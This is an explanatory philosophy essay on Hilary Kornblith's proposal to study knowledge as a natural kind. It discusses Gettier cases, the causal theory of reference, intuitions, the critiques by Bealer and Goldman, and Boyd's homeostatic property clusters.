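# Studying knowledge as a natural phenomenon instead of analysing the concept

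## Background: definitions of knowledge and natural kinds

Asking what gold is differs from asking what people mean by the word "gold". Chemists answered the first question by examining samples of the metal, and found that it is the element whose atoms have 79 protons. Most speakers mean something like a heavy, expensive yellow metal, and people talked about gold perfectly well for thousands of years before anyone had heard of protons.

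Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, can ask what knowledge is and what people mean when they say that somebody knows something. For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers thought their job was to study concepts. In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature*, the American philosopher Hilary Kornblith (2002) cites book titles from the period, such as *The Concept of Mind*, *The Concept of Law* and *The Concept of Knowledge*. He finds this view of philosophy natural and attractive but deeply mistaken. He thinks epistemologists should study knowledge roughly as chemists study gold, and that our concept of knowledge may turn out to be as incomplete or inaccurate as the old concept of gold was.

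### Conceptual analysis and the Gettier problem

Kornblith wants to replace conceptual analysis, in which a philosopher states necessary and sufficient conditions for a concept and tests them against judgements about cases. Epistemologists usually analyse knowledge that something is so, such as Susan's knowledge that Alyssa is a musician, as opposed to Susan's acquaintance with Alyssa. An analysis has the form "S knows that P if and only if ...", where S is a person and P is a proposition, something that can be true or false. A condition is necessary if nobody can know that P without meeting it, and a set of conditions is sufficient if everybody who meets all of them knows that P.

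According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), a proper analysis should be a necessary truth, so its conditions must match knowledge in every possible case, not just in actual ones. This is why epistemologists can test an analysis on invented stories. They assess each story by intuition, an immediate judgement, made without further investigation, about whether a described case falls under a term. An analysis fails if the person in even one story meets all the conditions but intuitively does not know.

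The best-known candidate defines knowledge as justified true belief:

S knows that P if and only if

1. P is true;
2. S believes that P; and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

The definition requires truth because nobody can know a falsehood. Eighty-four is not a prime number, for example, so nobody knows that it is. It requires belief because a person who does not accept a claim can hardly know it. The justification condition rules out lucky guesses. If William flips a coin, feels sure for no reason that it will land tails, and turns out to be right, his belief was true, but he did not know that the coin would land tails.

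Philosophers often call this the traditional definition, though the encyclopedia calls that label something of a convenient fiction, since it was mainly the definition's twentieth-century critics who spelled it out. The most important of them was Edmund Gettier, whose three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) begins with two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if a person is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it, the person is also justified in believing the second.

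He then describes two men, Smith and Jones, who have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. From this strong evidence, Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, which he has never counted. His conclusion is therefore true, and he has good reason to believe it. He does not know it, however, because he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket, when it is true because of the coins in his own. Cases like this, in which a justified belief is true by luck and so seems not to be knowledge, are now called Gettier cases, although similar ones go back at least to the Indian philosopher Dharmottara in the eighth century.

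An obvious repair is to add a fourth condition, that S did not infer P from anything false. This handles the case of Smith, who reasoned from the false premise that Jones would get the job. But a person can be lucky without inferring anything. Suppose that James sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes that there is a dog in the field. He is looking at a robot that nobody could tell from a dog by sight, and he has no idea that such robots exist. A real dog is also in the field, a few feet from the robot but hidden from his view. His belief is true and rests on ordinary eyesight, so most epistemologists would grant that it is justified, yet he seems not to know. A defender of the repair could insist that James does rely on a false premise, that the thing in front of him is a dog. The counterexample works only if seeing is not a kind of inference, a claim the encyclopedia qualifies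 with "arguably".

Since 1963, epistemologists have kept proposing conditions and finding counterexamples to them. In 1994, Linda Zagzebski offered a recipe for counterexamples to explain why this has not ended. It applies to any proposed extra condition that does not guarantee truth. One finds a case in which a belief is justified and meets the condition but is false, then alters the case so that the belief is true by luck. In one of her examples, Mary, who has good eyesight, sees a man in the living room and takes him for her husband, but he is her husband's brother, who looks very like him. If her husband is also in the room, out of sight, then her belief that her husband is there is true, but she still does not know it. The recipe fails if justification already guarantees truth, because then no justified belief is false. A few philosophers defend that position, which denies Gettier's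 first assumption, but it is not mainstream today. According to the encyclopedia's January 2026 revision, no analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance.

Kornblith's case does not depend on this record, though it makes people more willing to listen to him. He thinks that even a definition that survived every counterexample would tell us about our concept of knowledge rather than about knowledge itself. Some analysts would dispute this description of their work. The encyclopedia distinguishes philosophers who think they are mapping a concept from those who want to find the components of knowledge itself, much as a chemist analyses a sample, and notes that many never say which they are doing. Kornblith's objection to philosophers who already study knowledge itself has to be about their method, because they look for its components by consulting their own judgements about imaginary examples.

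### Natural kinds and the reference of kind terms

Kornblith's alternative depends on natural kinds, which are categories whose members share an underlying nature that supports explanation and prediction, regardless of what we think about it. Brown and Luper (2010), in *Naturalized Epistemology*, describe them as the kinds that figure in scientific laws and principles. Gold is a standard example. People presumably first noticed its colour, shine and malleability, but it took empirical work to establish that the samples had something deeper in common that was responsible for those features. The samples could have turned out to be different substances that merely looked alike. Kornblith uses "theoretical unity" for what the members of a natural kind have in common that explains why they behave alike. His example of a set without this unity is ships, shoes and sealing wax.

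On Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's causal theory of reference, people could talk about gold before they knew what it was, because a kind term refers to whatever kind its samples belong to, even if speakers describe the kind wrongly. In Kuukkanen's summary, the hidden essence that the instances share determines the reference directly, without any description. If a word instead referred to whatever fits the description that speakers have in mind, people who described gold wrongly would not have been talking about gold, and a chemist who corrected the description would have changed the subject.

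Suppose that early metalworkers pointed at some yellow lumps and called them "gold", that a few of the lumps were pyrite (fool's gold), and that the metalworkers were convinced gold was a mixture of other substances. The word would still refer to the element with 79 protons, because most of the lumps were made of it. This example illustrates the two points that Kornblith takes from the theory. The original samples need not all belong to the kind, and a word can keep its reference even if the most central beliefs of early investigators are false. The samples must, however, have some real unity for the word to refer to a kind. Kornblith accepts that if the samples of knowledge had none, we would have to conclude that there is no such thing as knowledge.

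Kornblith assumes the causal theory rather than arguing for it, so the book offers little to persuade a reader who rejects the theory for "gold". He argues that "knowledge" may work in the same way as "gold", with clear cases of knowledge in place of the yellow lumps. Even if the theory is right about "gold", there is still the question of whether knowledge has a hidden nature for the word to pick out. The answer depends partly on what a natural kind is, and Kornblith takes his theory of natural kinds from the philosopher Richard Boyd.

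Kornblith's account of the nature of knowledge comes from reliabilism, the view that a belief counts as justified, or as knowledge if true, when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Eyesight in good light is such a process, unlike wishful thinking. The believer need not be able to say which process produced the belief.

### Quine, the moderates and Kornblith

The proposal to study knowledge scientifically is part of a wider movement called naturalism in epistemology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology* treats the movement more as a general approach than as a single thesis, because naturalists agree that philosophical work on knowledge should be closely connected to empirical science but disagree about what that connection is. They all reject the view that epistemology is a priori, meaning that careful reflection can settle its questions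 without evidence from experience.

Contemporary discussion starts from the American philosopher W. V. Quine. According to Brown and Luper, he was arguing against the logical positivists, who divided sentences into those that are true only because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") and those that say something about the world. They assigned the first kind to philosophy and the second to science. Quine argued that nobody can draw this line sentence by sentence, because whole theories owe their truth partly to meaning and partly to fact. If he was right, which remains controversial, there is no separate set of conceptual truths for philosophers to discover by reflection alone.

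In "Epistemology Naturalized" (1969), Quine proposed that epistemology become "a chapter of psychology". It would study how a human being, as a physical system, gets from limited sensory stimulation to a rich description of a three-dimensional world. In *What Is Naturalistic Epistemology?*, Kornblith compares the change Quine wanted to the replacement of alchemy by chemistry, since psychology would take over whatever was genuine in the old questions and leave nothing else to ask. Critics replied that other questions did remain, including what knowledge is and how people ought to form their beliefs.

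Moderate naturalists, including Alvin Goldman, the best-known defender of reliabilism, accept this reply. They keep the traditional questions and much of the traditional method, and let science improve both. Goldman's review of Kornblith's collection *A Naturalistic Epistemology* gives an example. Psychologists have found that people regard robins as more typical birds than penguins, which fits badly with the idea that a concept is a list of strict conditions. Goldman responds that philosophers could give different weights to different properties and continue to judge hypothetical cases.

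Kornblith's view falls between these positions. He agrees with Quine that no part of epistemology is a priori, and he thinks epistemologists need not begin from the everyday concept of knowledge, just as chemists need not begin from everyday ideas about chemicals. Unlike Quine, he thinks "what is knowledge?" is a good question and one of special interest to philosophy. He also gives intuitions a modest role, which shrinks as theory advances.

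Selim Berker, in the teaching handout *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* (2007), separates the positions into three grades:

| Grade | What it asks of epistemology |
|---|---|
| Radical | Give way to the empirical study of how sensory input leads to cognitive output in human beings |
| Less radical | Use fundamentally the same methods as the natural sciences |
| Moderate | Let the results of the sciences inform theories about the proper criteria for knowledge and justified belief |

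Quine's proposal is radical in this sense. Berker puts Kornblith in the less radical grade, but sees a continual danger that he will slide into the moderate one. Citing scientific results is easy, and a moderate does it too. To stay where he wants to be, Kornblith has to get from those results to a theory of knowledge by scientific reasoning, without an intuition about what counts as knowledge doing the work at some step along the way. (The labels vary from writer to writer. Goldman's review has only two camps, and there Kornblith is the radical.)

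### Three commitments

Kusch and McKenna (2025), in *Kornblith, Naturalism, Relativism*, find three commitments running through Kornblith's epistemology:

- Epistemologists should investigate knowledge itself and not the concept of knowledge.
- Knowledge is a natural kind.
- Knowledge is reliably produced true belief.

Kornblith means these three claims to support one another. For instance, if knowledge is a natural kind, then studying the concept of knowledge seems an indirect way to learn about knowledge itself. Kusch and McKenna doubt that the claims fit together as well as he thinks, and argue that the claims lead him towards accepting many kinds of knowledge, although he wants only one.

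A philosopher can also hold any one of these commitments without the others. One could study knowledge itself and conclude that its instances share a social role, as do the social constructivists Kornblith mentions, who see knowledge as a vehicle of power. Another could agree that knowledge is a natural kind but expect its nature to involve more than reliability. Another could hold that we need conceptual analysis to determine which of the many kinds in the world the word "knowledge" refers to. Goldman accepts a theory of knowledge very close to Kornblith's but defends conceptual analysis, and he has called it "dubious" that knowledge is a natural kind.

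## The argument for studying knowledge and not the concept

Kornblith argues for his method in the first chapter of *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature*. He does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Epistemologists want to understand knowledge, which exists whether or not anybody has a concept of it.
2. Clear cases of knowledge have a theoretical unity, as samples of gold do.
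3. The word "knowledge" refers to whatever kind those cases belong to, even if speakers have false beliefs about it.
4. So our concept of knowledge may be incomplete or wrong, and a perfect analysis of the concept could still misdescribe knowledge.
5. People who can examine a thing directly should do so, instead of examining what they already believe about it.
6. Scientists can examine knowledge directly.
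7. So epistemologists should investigate knowledge empirically, and give intuitions less weight as their theories improve.

The chapter contains little evidence that cases of knowledge have a theoretical unity. Kornblith says that almost all epistemologists already believe they do, and he leaves the evidence to his second chapter, on animal behaviour. Before that, he argues only that if knowledge has a nature the way gold does, epistemologists should study it the way chemists study gold.

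### The rock collector

Kornblith's model is a rock collector who has come across an interesting kind of stone and wants to find out what it is. *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* divides her work into five steps:

1. She gathers some obvious samples.
2. She looks for a deeper property that the samples share and that explains the features she first noticed.
3. If she finds one, she concludes that the samples belong to a natural kind, and develops more detailed theories of what unites them.
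4. As her theories improve, they change her judgement of which features matter in classifying a stone.
5. She may decide that some of her original samples do not belong after all.

She never has to analyse her concept of the stone, which may be sketchy or wrong. But she already has beliefs about what makes two stones alike, even if she has never put them into words, so from the beginning she sorts stones by hardness and ignores their size. Other beginners who sort stones the same way probably share those beliefs.

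The collector cannot know in advance what, if anything, her stones have in common. What people call jade, for example, turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical compositions. A collection of pretty pebbles might have nothing in common except that the collector liked them.

On Kornblith's view, an epistemologist also starts with obvious samples, such as a person who looks out of the window and knows that it is raining, and then tries to find what the samples share. The analogy is weaker when it comes to what this shared property has to explain. The collector knows that it has to explain the features that caught her eye, perhaps a green colour and an unusual toughness. In his first chapter, Kornblith only hints that the nature of knowledge should explain why knowledge is worth pursuing. He gives a more definite answer in the second chapter, that it should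 explain the successful behaviour of animals.

### What becomes of intuitions

If Kornblith is right, a philosopher's intuition about a Gettier case is the same sort of judgement as the collector's judgement that a new stone belongs with the others. It is immediate but depends on many beliefs about the world. He concludes that intuitions are a posteriori, meaning that they depend on experience, even though people cannot tell by introspection which of their beliefs shaped them.

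In the book, he points to examples of intuition without defining it and leaves open what they have in common, much as the collector would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links an earlier paper of his to the proposal that an intuition is a belief that a person forms without consciously inferring it from another. One problem is that this definition also covers ordinary perception and memory. Another is that people can have intuitions they do not believe. For example, someone who has worked through a probability puzzle may accept the surprising answer while the wrong one still seems right.

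Kornblith gives intuitions weight at the start of an investigation, because nobody could make progress if untrained judgement were no guide to the subject at all. Once a good theory is available, an earlier intuition counts for little unless the theory supports it. He thinks a judgement shaped by a bad theory should be corrected with a better theory. Some philosophers instead dismiss an intuition because a theory has influenced it, and look for a purer judgement, but Kornblith thinks there is none to find.

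New intuitions keep appearing as theories advance. Philosophers of mind used to consult their intuitions about whether a creature that never behaved as if it were in pain could be in pain. More recently they have argued about whether magnetosomes, tiny magnetic structures that help steer some bacteria towards water with little oxygen, represent the direction of the magnetic field or the absence of oxygen. No theory yet settles this, so philosophers rely on intuition, but only people who know some biology have any intuition about it.

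Kornblith also thinks that intuitions have to be widely shared to be of much use. A philosopher whose intuition nobody else shares should suspect that she has made a mistake. But Kornblith thinks people agree because they share background beliefs, and if they all judge a case the same way because they hold the same false belief, their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

Kornblith's main example of an intuition that changed with experience concerns certainty. Descartes thought that knowledge requires certainty because he believed that the sciences could achieve lasting results only if their claims were absolutely guaranteed. The sciences went on to achieve lasting results without such a guarantee, and now almost everybody finds it obvious that people can know things without being certain of them. Kornblith regards this as an indirect lesson from the history of science, though it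 may look like an insight that anyone could reach by reflection. Such lessons take a long time to become common sense, so he expects current intuitions to lag behind current evidence.

The example is weaker than it looks. Kornblith cites no evidence that ordinary people ever shared Descartes's standard, and they presumably said they knew where the well was without claiming to be infallible. The demand for certainty may have been Descartes's theory rather than a common intuition. Even if people's judgements did change, a conceptual analyst could say that "knowledge" had come to express a different concept. To rule this out, Kornblith has to assume that the word kept the same reference.

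### Imagined cases

Kornblith argues that people often have good reason to consult their own beliefs about things outside their minds, as philosophers do when they examine their intuitions. Somebody who is asked about rocks can answer from what she already believes about them. This is sensible if her beliefs are accurate or she has no better source, but less sensible if she can go and look at the rocks. *Philosophical Concepts as Natural Kind Concepts* adds that experience can correct the false beliefs that people start with about a kind such as water. Somebody who only judges imagined cases gets no such correction, because she has to use the concept itself to judge them.

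Kornblith says imagined cases are too narrow a test of a theory of knowledge because investigation turns up possibilities that nobody had imagined or could have imagined. For instance, nobody sorting minerals by eye would have guessed that diamond and graphite are both pure carbon. He says imagined cases are also too broad a test because people can imagine things that the laws of nature rule out. A geologist's classification does not need to cover a rock whose colour, hardness and malleability could never occur together, and he thinks a theory of knowledge does not need to fit impossible cases either.

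However, the restriction to physically possible cases does not exclude the best-known counterexamples. The laws of nature allow Smith to have ten coins in his pocket, and a real dog to stand near a robot dog. Kornblith therefore needs some other reason to discount intuitions about these cases.

Alvin Goldman, the reliabilist who defends conceptual analysis, draws a different conclusion from the use of imagined cases. In *Philosophical intuitions* (2007), he points out that philosophers treat imagined and real examples alike, which scientists never do. Scientists build expensive equipment to examine real objects, and they would not bother if they could learn as much by consulting their intuitions. Unless philosophers are badly deluded or have some magical shortcut, he argues, they must be studying something else. He had already proposed in *Philosophical theory and intuitional evidence* (2002)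 that a person's intuitions are evidence about her own concept, which is a psychological structure in her mind. This would explain why intuitions are reliable, since a person's concept of knowledge plausibly helps cause her judgements about who knows what.

Goldman's argument is about what philosophers have been doing, whereas Kornblith wants to change what they do. Kornblith can say that consulting one's beliefs was an easy first step and that many philosophers never went further. He thinks that naturalists have now gone further, and compares Goldman's early papers with the later ones, which use much more psychology. His examples of the newer research include psychological studies of inference and concept formation, and studies of how scientists divide up their work. A critic can agree that all of this is good science and still ask why it counts as the study of knowledge rather than of reasoning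 or institutions.

### Changing the subject

Frank Jackson, another defender of conceptual analysis, thinks that some beliefs about a subject define it. People's judgments about possible cases reveal their implicit theory of the subject and show which properties are most central to it. Someone who denies that it has those properties has changed the subject. If a scientist claimed that people can know things that are false, for example, Jackson could reply that she was no longer talking about knowledge.

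Kornblith replies that the subject being studied does not depend on which beliefs about it are central. On the causal theory, a word can keep its reference even if people give up those beliefs. For example, indivisibility was once about as central to the idea of an atom as anything, and the word comes from the Greek for "uncuttable". Yet the physicists who split atoms were still studying atoms, and had discovered something about them.

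Jackson's side can answer that speakers' understanding still determines what a word picks out. *A solution to the problem of analysis* (2016) follows Jackson and the philosopher David Chalmers in analysing the concept of water as "the actual watery stuff of our acquaintance". An analysis of this kind reveals what chemists had to examine to find out what water is, but not that it is H2O. Nimtz (2004) reports that even Kripke and Putnam think people gain some a priori knowledge when they fix the reference of a word, but he agrees with them that none of it amounts to a substantial truth about the kind. If the same is true of "knowledge", analysis might show that the word refers to whatever unites the clear cases, but nobody would call that a theory of knowledge. Kornblith can accept this, since he says only that the concept need not do "very much" of the work of defining the subject.

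A further objection is that knowledge could be a natural kind even if "knowledge" is not a natural-kind term. In *Conceptual analysis and natural kinds*, Horvath (2016) thinks the argument against conceptual analysis fails and gets much of its appeal from the principle that a natural kind must have a natural-kind concept. The phrase "the cheapest metal on the market" may happen to pick out iron, a natural kind, but studying iron atoms would never reveal what it is to be the cheapest metal. So even if Kornblith shows that reliably produced true belief is a natural kind, he must also show that our word "knowledge" works like "gold" and not like this phrase.

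The origin of the causal theory is awkward for Kornblith. Philosophers accepted the theory largely because of imagined cases, including some he lists as examples of appeals to intuition. The best known is Putnam's Twin Earth, a distant planet with a liquid that looks and behaves just like water but is not H2O. Most philosophers judge that our word "water" does not refer to this liquid. Chemistry probably rules out such a liquid, so by Kornblith's own standard a theory of reference need not account for it. He would do better to support the causal theory with real episodes such as the history of the atom.

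### Bealer's charge of self-defeat

The philosopher George Bealer argues that naturalists cannot consistently hold their own view. In *The incoherence of empiricism* (1992), he argues against the claim that a person's only evidence consists of experiences or observations. He wants to persuade even convinced empiricists, so his three arguments try to expose difficulties inside their position. He understands an intuition as an intellectual seeming instead of a sensory one, and he thinks it is a priori.

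The first objection concerns starting points. Philosophers of every school, including naturalists, use intuitions as evidence, as Bealer (1996) illustrates with a Gettier case about a traveller who passes what look like herds of sheep. Yet the naturalists' theory of evidence excludes intuitions. Kornblith replies that it excludes a priori intuitions, whereas the ones naturalists use are empirical judgements. *Bursting Bealer's Bubble* (2020) argues instead that Bealer begs the question against Quine by assuming foundationalism, the view that some beliefs have a justification that does not come from the person's other beliefs.

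Bealer's second argument, about norms, is that people need a priori intuition to follow rules of inference, so naturalists who reject such intuition have little room for legitimate belief of any kind. Laurence BonJour, another defender of the a priori, has called rejecting it "intellectual suicide". Kornblith answers that a rule of inference is legitimate if it tends to lead to true beliefs in the environments where people live. Psychologists can investigate which rules do, and a person can reason well without having checked their own rules. Some rules that seem perfect in theory would take far too much computation for anyone to use.

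Third, Bealer argues that words such as "justified" and "evidence" do not belong to the basic vocabulary of the natural sciences, so naturalists cannot use them even to state their own theory. Kornblith replies that naturalists do not have to reduce everything to physics. He holds that a term is legitimate if it belongs to a successful empirical theory and refers to something with real unity, and that "knowledge" can meet that standard as well as a term from biology can.

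These replies rely on reliabilism and on the theoretical unity of knowledge, neither of which Kornblith has established by this point in the book. He doesn't need to have established them to answer Bealer's charge that naturalism contradicts itself, because he only has to describe a consistent version of it. Relying on them would be a serious fault if he were trying to refute Bealer's own view. Paul Roth, who reviewed the book and rejects the claim that knowledge is a natural kind, agrees that Kornblith answers the defenders of intuition effectively. But *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* points out a remaining difficulty, which is that theories of what a natural kind is seem to depend on armchair reasoning and intuitions, and Kornblith's whole model depends on such a theory.

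Kornblith suspects that Bealer's deeper worry is that science will take over philosophy. He replies that although biology depends on chemistry, biologists need not fear that chemists will take over their subject. Philosophers likewise have their own questions about knowledge and evidence, even if they need scientific results to answer them.

### Goldman's defence of the folk concept

Goldman wants epistemologists first to describe the everyday concepts that people use to evaluate beliefs, and then to develop better ones with the help of science. He accepts that everyday concepts contain false assumptions, but argues that without a description of the concepts, no one would know what to criticise or replace. Like Jackson, he thinks that the new concepts must stay fairly close to the old ones, or epistemologists will have changed the subject.

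Kornblith replies that nobody would give chemists this advice, since they could investigate chemicals without first spending centuries analysing everyday ideas about them. The comparison is fair up to a point, because using a concept to pick out samples is much easier than analysing it. Early chemists could collect sour-tasting liquids without a definition of "acid". But Kornblith himself says the reply works only if knowledge is a natural kind, which Goldman doubts.

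Some philosophers take positions in between. Levin (2013), in *Armchair methodology and epistemological naturalism*, argues that armchair methods can produce theories that respond to empirical findings, so naturalists can keep them almost unchanged. Giacomo Melis, in a review of Kornblith's selected papers, accepts for the sake of argument that epistemologists should care about knowledge itself, but sees no obvious reason to abandon conceptual analysis rather than reform it. He suggests that the concept of knowledge might be relevant because nobody can know something without having the concepts needed to believe it. This reason is weak, as he partly recognises, because a person may need the concept of rain to know that it is raining, but she does not need the concept of knowledge.

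Kornblith returned to Goldman's methods in "Naturalism and Intuitions" (2007), citing the finding that people regard robins as more typical birds than penguins. Such typicality effects count against what psychologists call the classical view, that concepts consist of necessary and sufficient conditions. Those conditions would not explain the effects, since robins and penguins would both meet the conditions for being a bird. The forum post *Concepts Don't Work That Way* goes further, saying that philosophers have long failed to find successful analyses because they have been looking for something that does not exist.

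That conclusion does not follow from typicality alone. People may find 3 a more typical odd number than 447, but "odd" has a strict definition and both numbers meet it. Goldman, who accounts for typicality by weighting a concept's properties, notes in his review of the selected papers that psychologists discovered typicality effects by asking people to classify examples. He is right that the effects do not discredit the study of concepts. They do threaten the older practice of rejecting an analysis because of a single counterexample, since a weighted concept may have no sharp boundary.

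### Which phenomenon is knowledge?

In the same review, Goldman raises three problems for studying the phenomenon instead of the concept. One is that the phenomenon may not exist. Philosophers could analyse what it is to be a unicorn, but nobody could investigate unicorns empirically. This is only a minor problem for Kornblith's view of knowledge, because he accepts that knowledge might turn out not to exist and thinks this very unlikely. The example still shows that people can understand a concept that applies to nothing. A sceptic who denies that anybody knows anything must have some idea of what knowledge would be, and she cannot have got it from samples.

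Another problem is that some concepts may not match any natural kind. Goldman asks whether Kornblith would have epistemologists stay silent about justification, rationality and evidence if these turned out not to be natural kinds. This problem is less serious for Kornblith's claim about knowledge than for his general claim that philosophers should model their work on the study of natural kinds. He cites philosophical work that does not rely on intuitions, such as Noam Chomsky's argument that children are born with a capacity for learning language. But *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* casts doubt on whether all of his examples are wholly empirical investigations of natural kinds. Philosophers might be able to do without intuitions in some areas and still have no natural kind to investigate there.

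Goldman's remaining objection is that there are too many phenomena to choose from. Some beliefs are true, some are justified, and some are both true and reliably produced, which is the category Kornblith prefers. Each response to Gettier marks out another category. Researchers could study any of these, so somebody has to decide which one is knowledge. Goldman thinks this decision will inevitably rely on something like the traditional method of asking which beliefs people intuitively count as knowledge.

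The causal theory answers part of this. Kornblith can begin, because he lets intuitions pick out the first samples. If he also uses clear cases of ignorance, he can eliminate some candidates. William's lucky guess about the coin shows that true belief is not enough for knowledge, and any justified false belief shows that justification is not enough either.

A sample always belongs to many categories. A lump of gold is also a lump of metal, so pointing at it and saying "gold" does not determine whether the word refers to gold or to metal. Philosophers call this the "qua" problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker has to pick out the lump *as* gold. Iikawa and Sasaki conclude in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms* that the causal theory cannot determine a unique referent for a kind term. Likewise, a sample of knowledge, such as the belief of someone who looks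 out of the window and sees rain, is a justified true belief, a reliably produced true belief, and a belief that meets almost every condition proposed since Gettier. These categories differ only in unusual cases, such as that of James and the robot dog, and a collection of ordinary samples will not include any.

To choose between them, Kornblith has to ask which category has the explanatory role. The structure of gold atoms explains why gold is yellow when most metals are grey, while being a metal does not. He can say that knowledge is whichever candidate best explains what knowledge is supposed to explain. That would make the choice empirical, as he wants. If the best theory implied that James knows there is a dog in the field, Kornblith could discard the intuition that James does not know this, as the collector discards a misplaced stone. But the causal theory does not determine which explanation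 is best, so Kornblith's answer to Goldman depends on his evidence that scientists need the category of reliably produced true belief, and not a weaker one, to explain animal behaviour.

Different sciences might also need different categories. Melis asks why Kornblith looks only to the natural sciences, when the human sciences have paid much more attention to knowledge. *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind* contrasts the role of knowledge in cognitive neuroscience with its role in the animal research that Kornblith relies on. In *Kornblith and His Critics* (2025), Kusch and McKenna urge Kornblith to accept a "promiscuous pluralism", which they think would threaten his claim that epistemologists should study knowledge itself. If several kinds fit the samples and each explains something, epistemologists who want to study knowledge itself still have to choose which kind to study,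 and they may have to ask what people use the concept for.

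## What would make knowledge a natural kind

Many philosophers have thought that every natural kind has an essence, a property that all and only its members have. Gold fits this idea well, but biological species fit it badly, because their members vary and species evolve. Richard Boyd proposed a more flexible account, on which a kind is a homeostatic property cluster, meaning a group of properties that occur together because something keeps them together. Kornblith adopts Boyd's theory, so he has to show that knowledge is such a cluster.

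### Homeostatic property clusters

Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps its temperature and the salt in its blood within narrow limits while its surroundings change. Boyd extended the idea to groups of properties. On his account, a kind of this sort has three features:

1. Several properties occur together far more often than they would by chance, although a member of the kind may lack some of them.
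2. There is a causal explanation for this. Some of the properties help to bring about others, or an underlying mechanism produces them, or both.
3. People who find the properties together in some cases can therefore expect to find them together in new cases. Philosophers call such a category projectable.

Tigers are a clear example of a natural kind. They have striped coats, long canine teeth, retractable claws and a gut suited to meat, and they usually hunt alone. Tigers mate with other tigers, so the genes behind these features stay within one population, and cubs that inherit the genes develop much as their parents did. Some of the features also support one another. A gut suited to meat would be little use to an animal that could not catch prey, so the teeth and claws help keep such a gut in the population.

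A vet who has examined a dozen tigers can predict a good deal about the thirteenth, such as how its gut is built and roughly how long a pregnancy will last. Examining a dozen striped things, including a zebra, a wasp and a barber's pole, would allow no predictions about the next one except that it has stripes. The vet's predictions can fail, because not every tiger has every property in the cluster. A tiger that has lost its teeth is still a tiger, and so is a cub born with hardly any stripes.

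Knowledge does not seem to tolerate exceptions in this way. On Kornblith's account, a false belief is not knowledge, however reliable the process that produced it. He can reply that some clusters are stricter than others. Berker's teaching handout, *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions*, gives H2O as another example of a cluster. Its properties are two hydrogen atoms, one oxygen atom and a certain bond between them, and every water molecule has all of these. But if knowledge is a strict cluster, its nature consists of necessary and sufficient conditions, which is the form of answer conceptual analysts were looking for. Kornblith would differ from them only in how he finds the conditions.

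### What could hold knowledge together

In a passage quoted in *Challenging Exclusionary Naturalism* (Cockram, 2014), Kornblith lists the properties that cluster together in knowledge. The beliefs are true and reliably produced. They help produce behaviour that meets an animal's biological needs, so they are part of the Darwinian explanation of why the species has kept its traits.

According to Kornblith, natural selection holds these properties together. Suppose squirrels bury nuts in autumn and look for them in winter. A squirrel with a good memory for places has mostly true beliefs about where its nuts are, so it eats better and leaves more young, which inherit its capacity for accurate memory. Over many generations, the reliable capacity produces true beliefs, which lead to successful behaviour, which keeps the capacity in the population. Because this process depends on the fit between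 an organism and its surroundings, Kornblith calls knowledge an "ecological kind".

Berker doubts that being a belief, being true and being reliably produced maintain one another in the way the definition requires. He also finds the definition unclear. If it requires only that the properties keep occurring together as conditions change, it counts too many categories as natural kinds. If it requires the properties to help keep the cluster stable, it seems to exclude quarks, which are clear examples of natural kinds even though their mass and charge do not maintain each other. Stability also comes in degrees, and it is unclear how much a natural kind needs.

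Truth and reliable production go together, but no mechanism is needed to keep them together. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs, so it follows from the definition that most reliably produced beliefs are true. Similarly, good archers usually hit the target because that is what being a good archer means. By contrast, nobody could work out the link between a tiger's stripes and its claws from the meaning of "striped".

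The squirrel example does contain a causal link from true beliefs back to the reliable capacity. However, selection preserves the capacity rather than individual beliefs, since no squirrel inherits the belief that there is a nut under a particular oak. So the homeostatic cluster seems to consist of a reliable capacity and the successes that sustain it, and each case of knowledge seems to be a product of that cluster. Kornblith may accept this. He says that true belief is enough to explain why one animal succeeds on one occasion, and that researchers need knowledge to explain the capacities of a species. But epistemologists mostly ask about individual beliefs, for example whether James knows that there is a dog in the field.

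The cluster must also persist when the environment changes, and reliability often does not. Newly hatched sea turtles find the water by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon. This works on a dark beach, but the lights of a nearby hotel can send them inland. If hatchlings have beliefs about where the sea is, artificial light can make those beliefs unreliable, whereas a tiger keeps its stripes in a zoo. Kornblith can reply that animals learn and that selection restores the fit between their beliefs and the environment over generations, but sometimes a species dies out before this happens.

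Other philosophers have asked whether truth can play the causal role Kornblith gives it. If knowledge is whatever mental state causes an animal's behaviour, truth seems to play no part, because truth is a relation between a belief and the world. Two squirrels in the same mental state will dig the same way, even if a thief has already emptied one of the holes. Kornblith therefore needs knowledge to explain why the behaviour succeeds, since only one of the squirrels gets a nut.

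But selection favours beliefs that increase fitness, and a false belief sometimes increases fitness more than a true one. Suppose that one rustle in twenty is a fox and the rest are wind. A rabbit loses 1 unit of fitness by running away and 100 by staying put when there is a fox. A rabbit that takes every rustle for a fox loses 1 unit per rustle, while one that takes every rustle for wind loses 5 on average. Selection would therefore favour the rabbit that always believes there is a fox, although it is wrong nineteen times out of twenty.

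One reply is that the nervous rabbit may believe only that there might be a fox, which is true. The rabbit also survives its false alarms partly because it is right about where its burrow is. These points make it plausible, but do not guarantee, that selection generally favours true beliefs. For any particular capacity, Kornblith needs evidence that selection favoured accuracy and not just caution.

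### From explanation to natural kind

In *Knowledge as Natural Phenomenon* (2002), the second chapter of his book, Kornblith argues that when researchers attribute knowledge to animals, the attribution plays a causal and explanatory role. From this he concludes that knowledge is a natural kind. He also concludes that people have always used the word "knowledge" to talk about reliably produced true belief. Joachim Horvath, who thinks that a natural kind need not have a natural-kind concept, disagrees that an explanatory role makes knowledge a natural kind. He also disagrees that conceptual analysis would be useless if knowledge were one.

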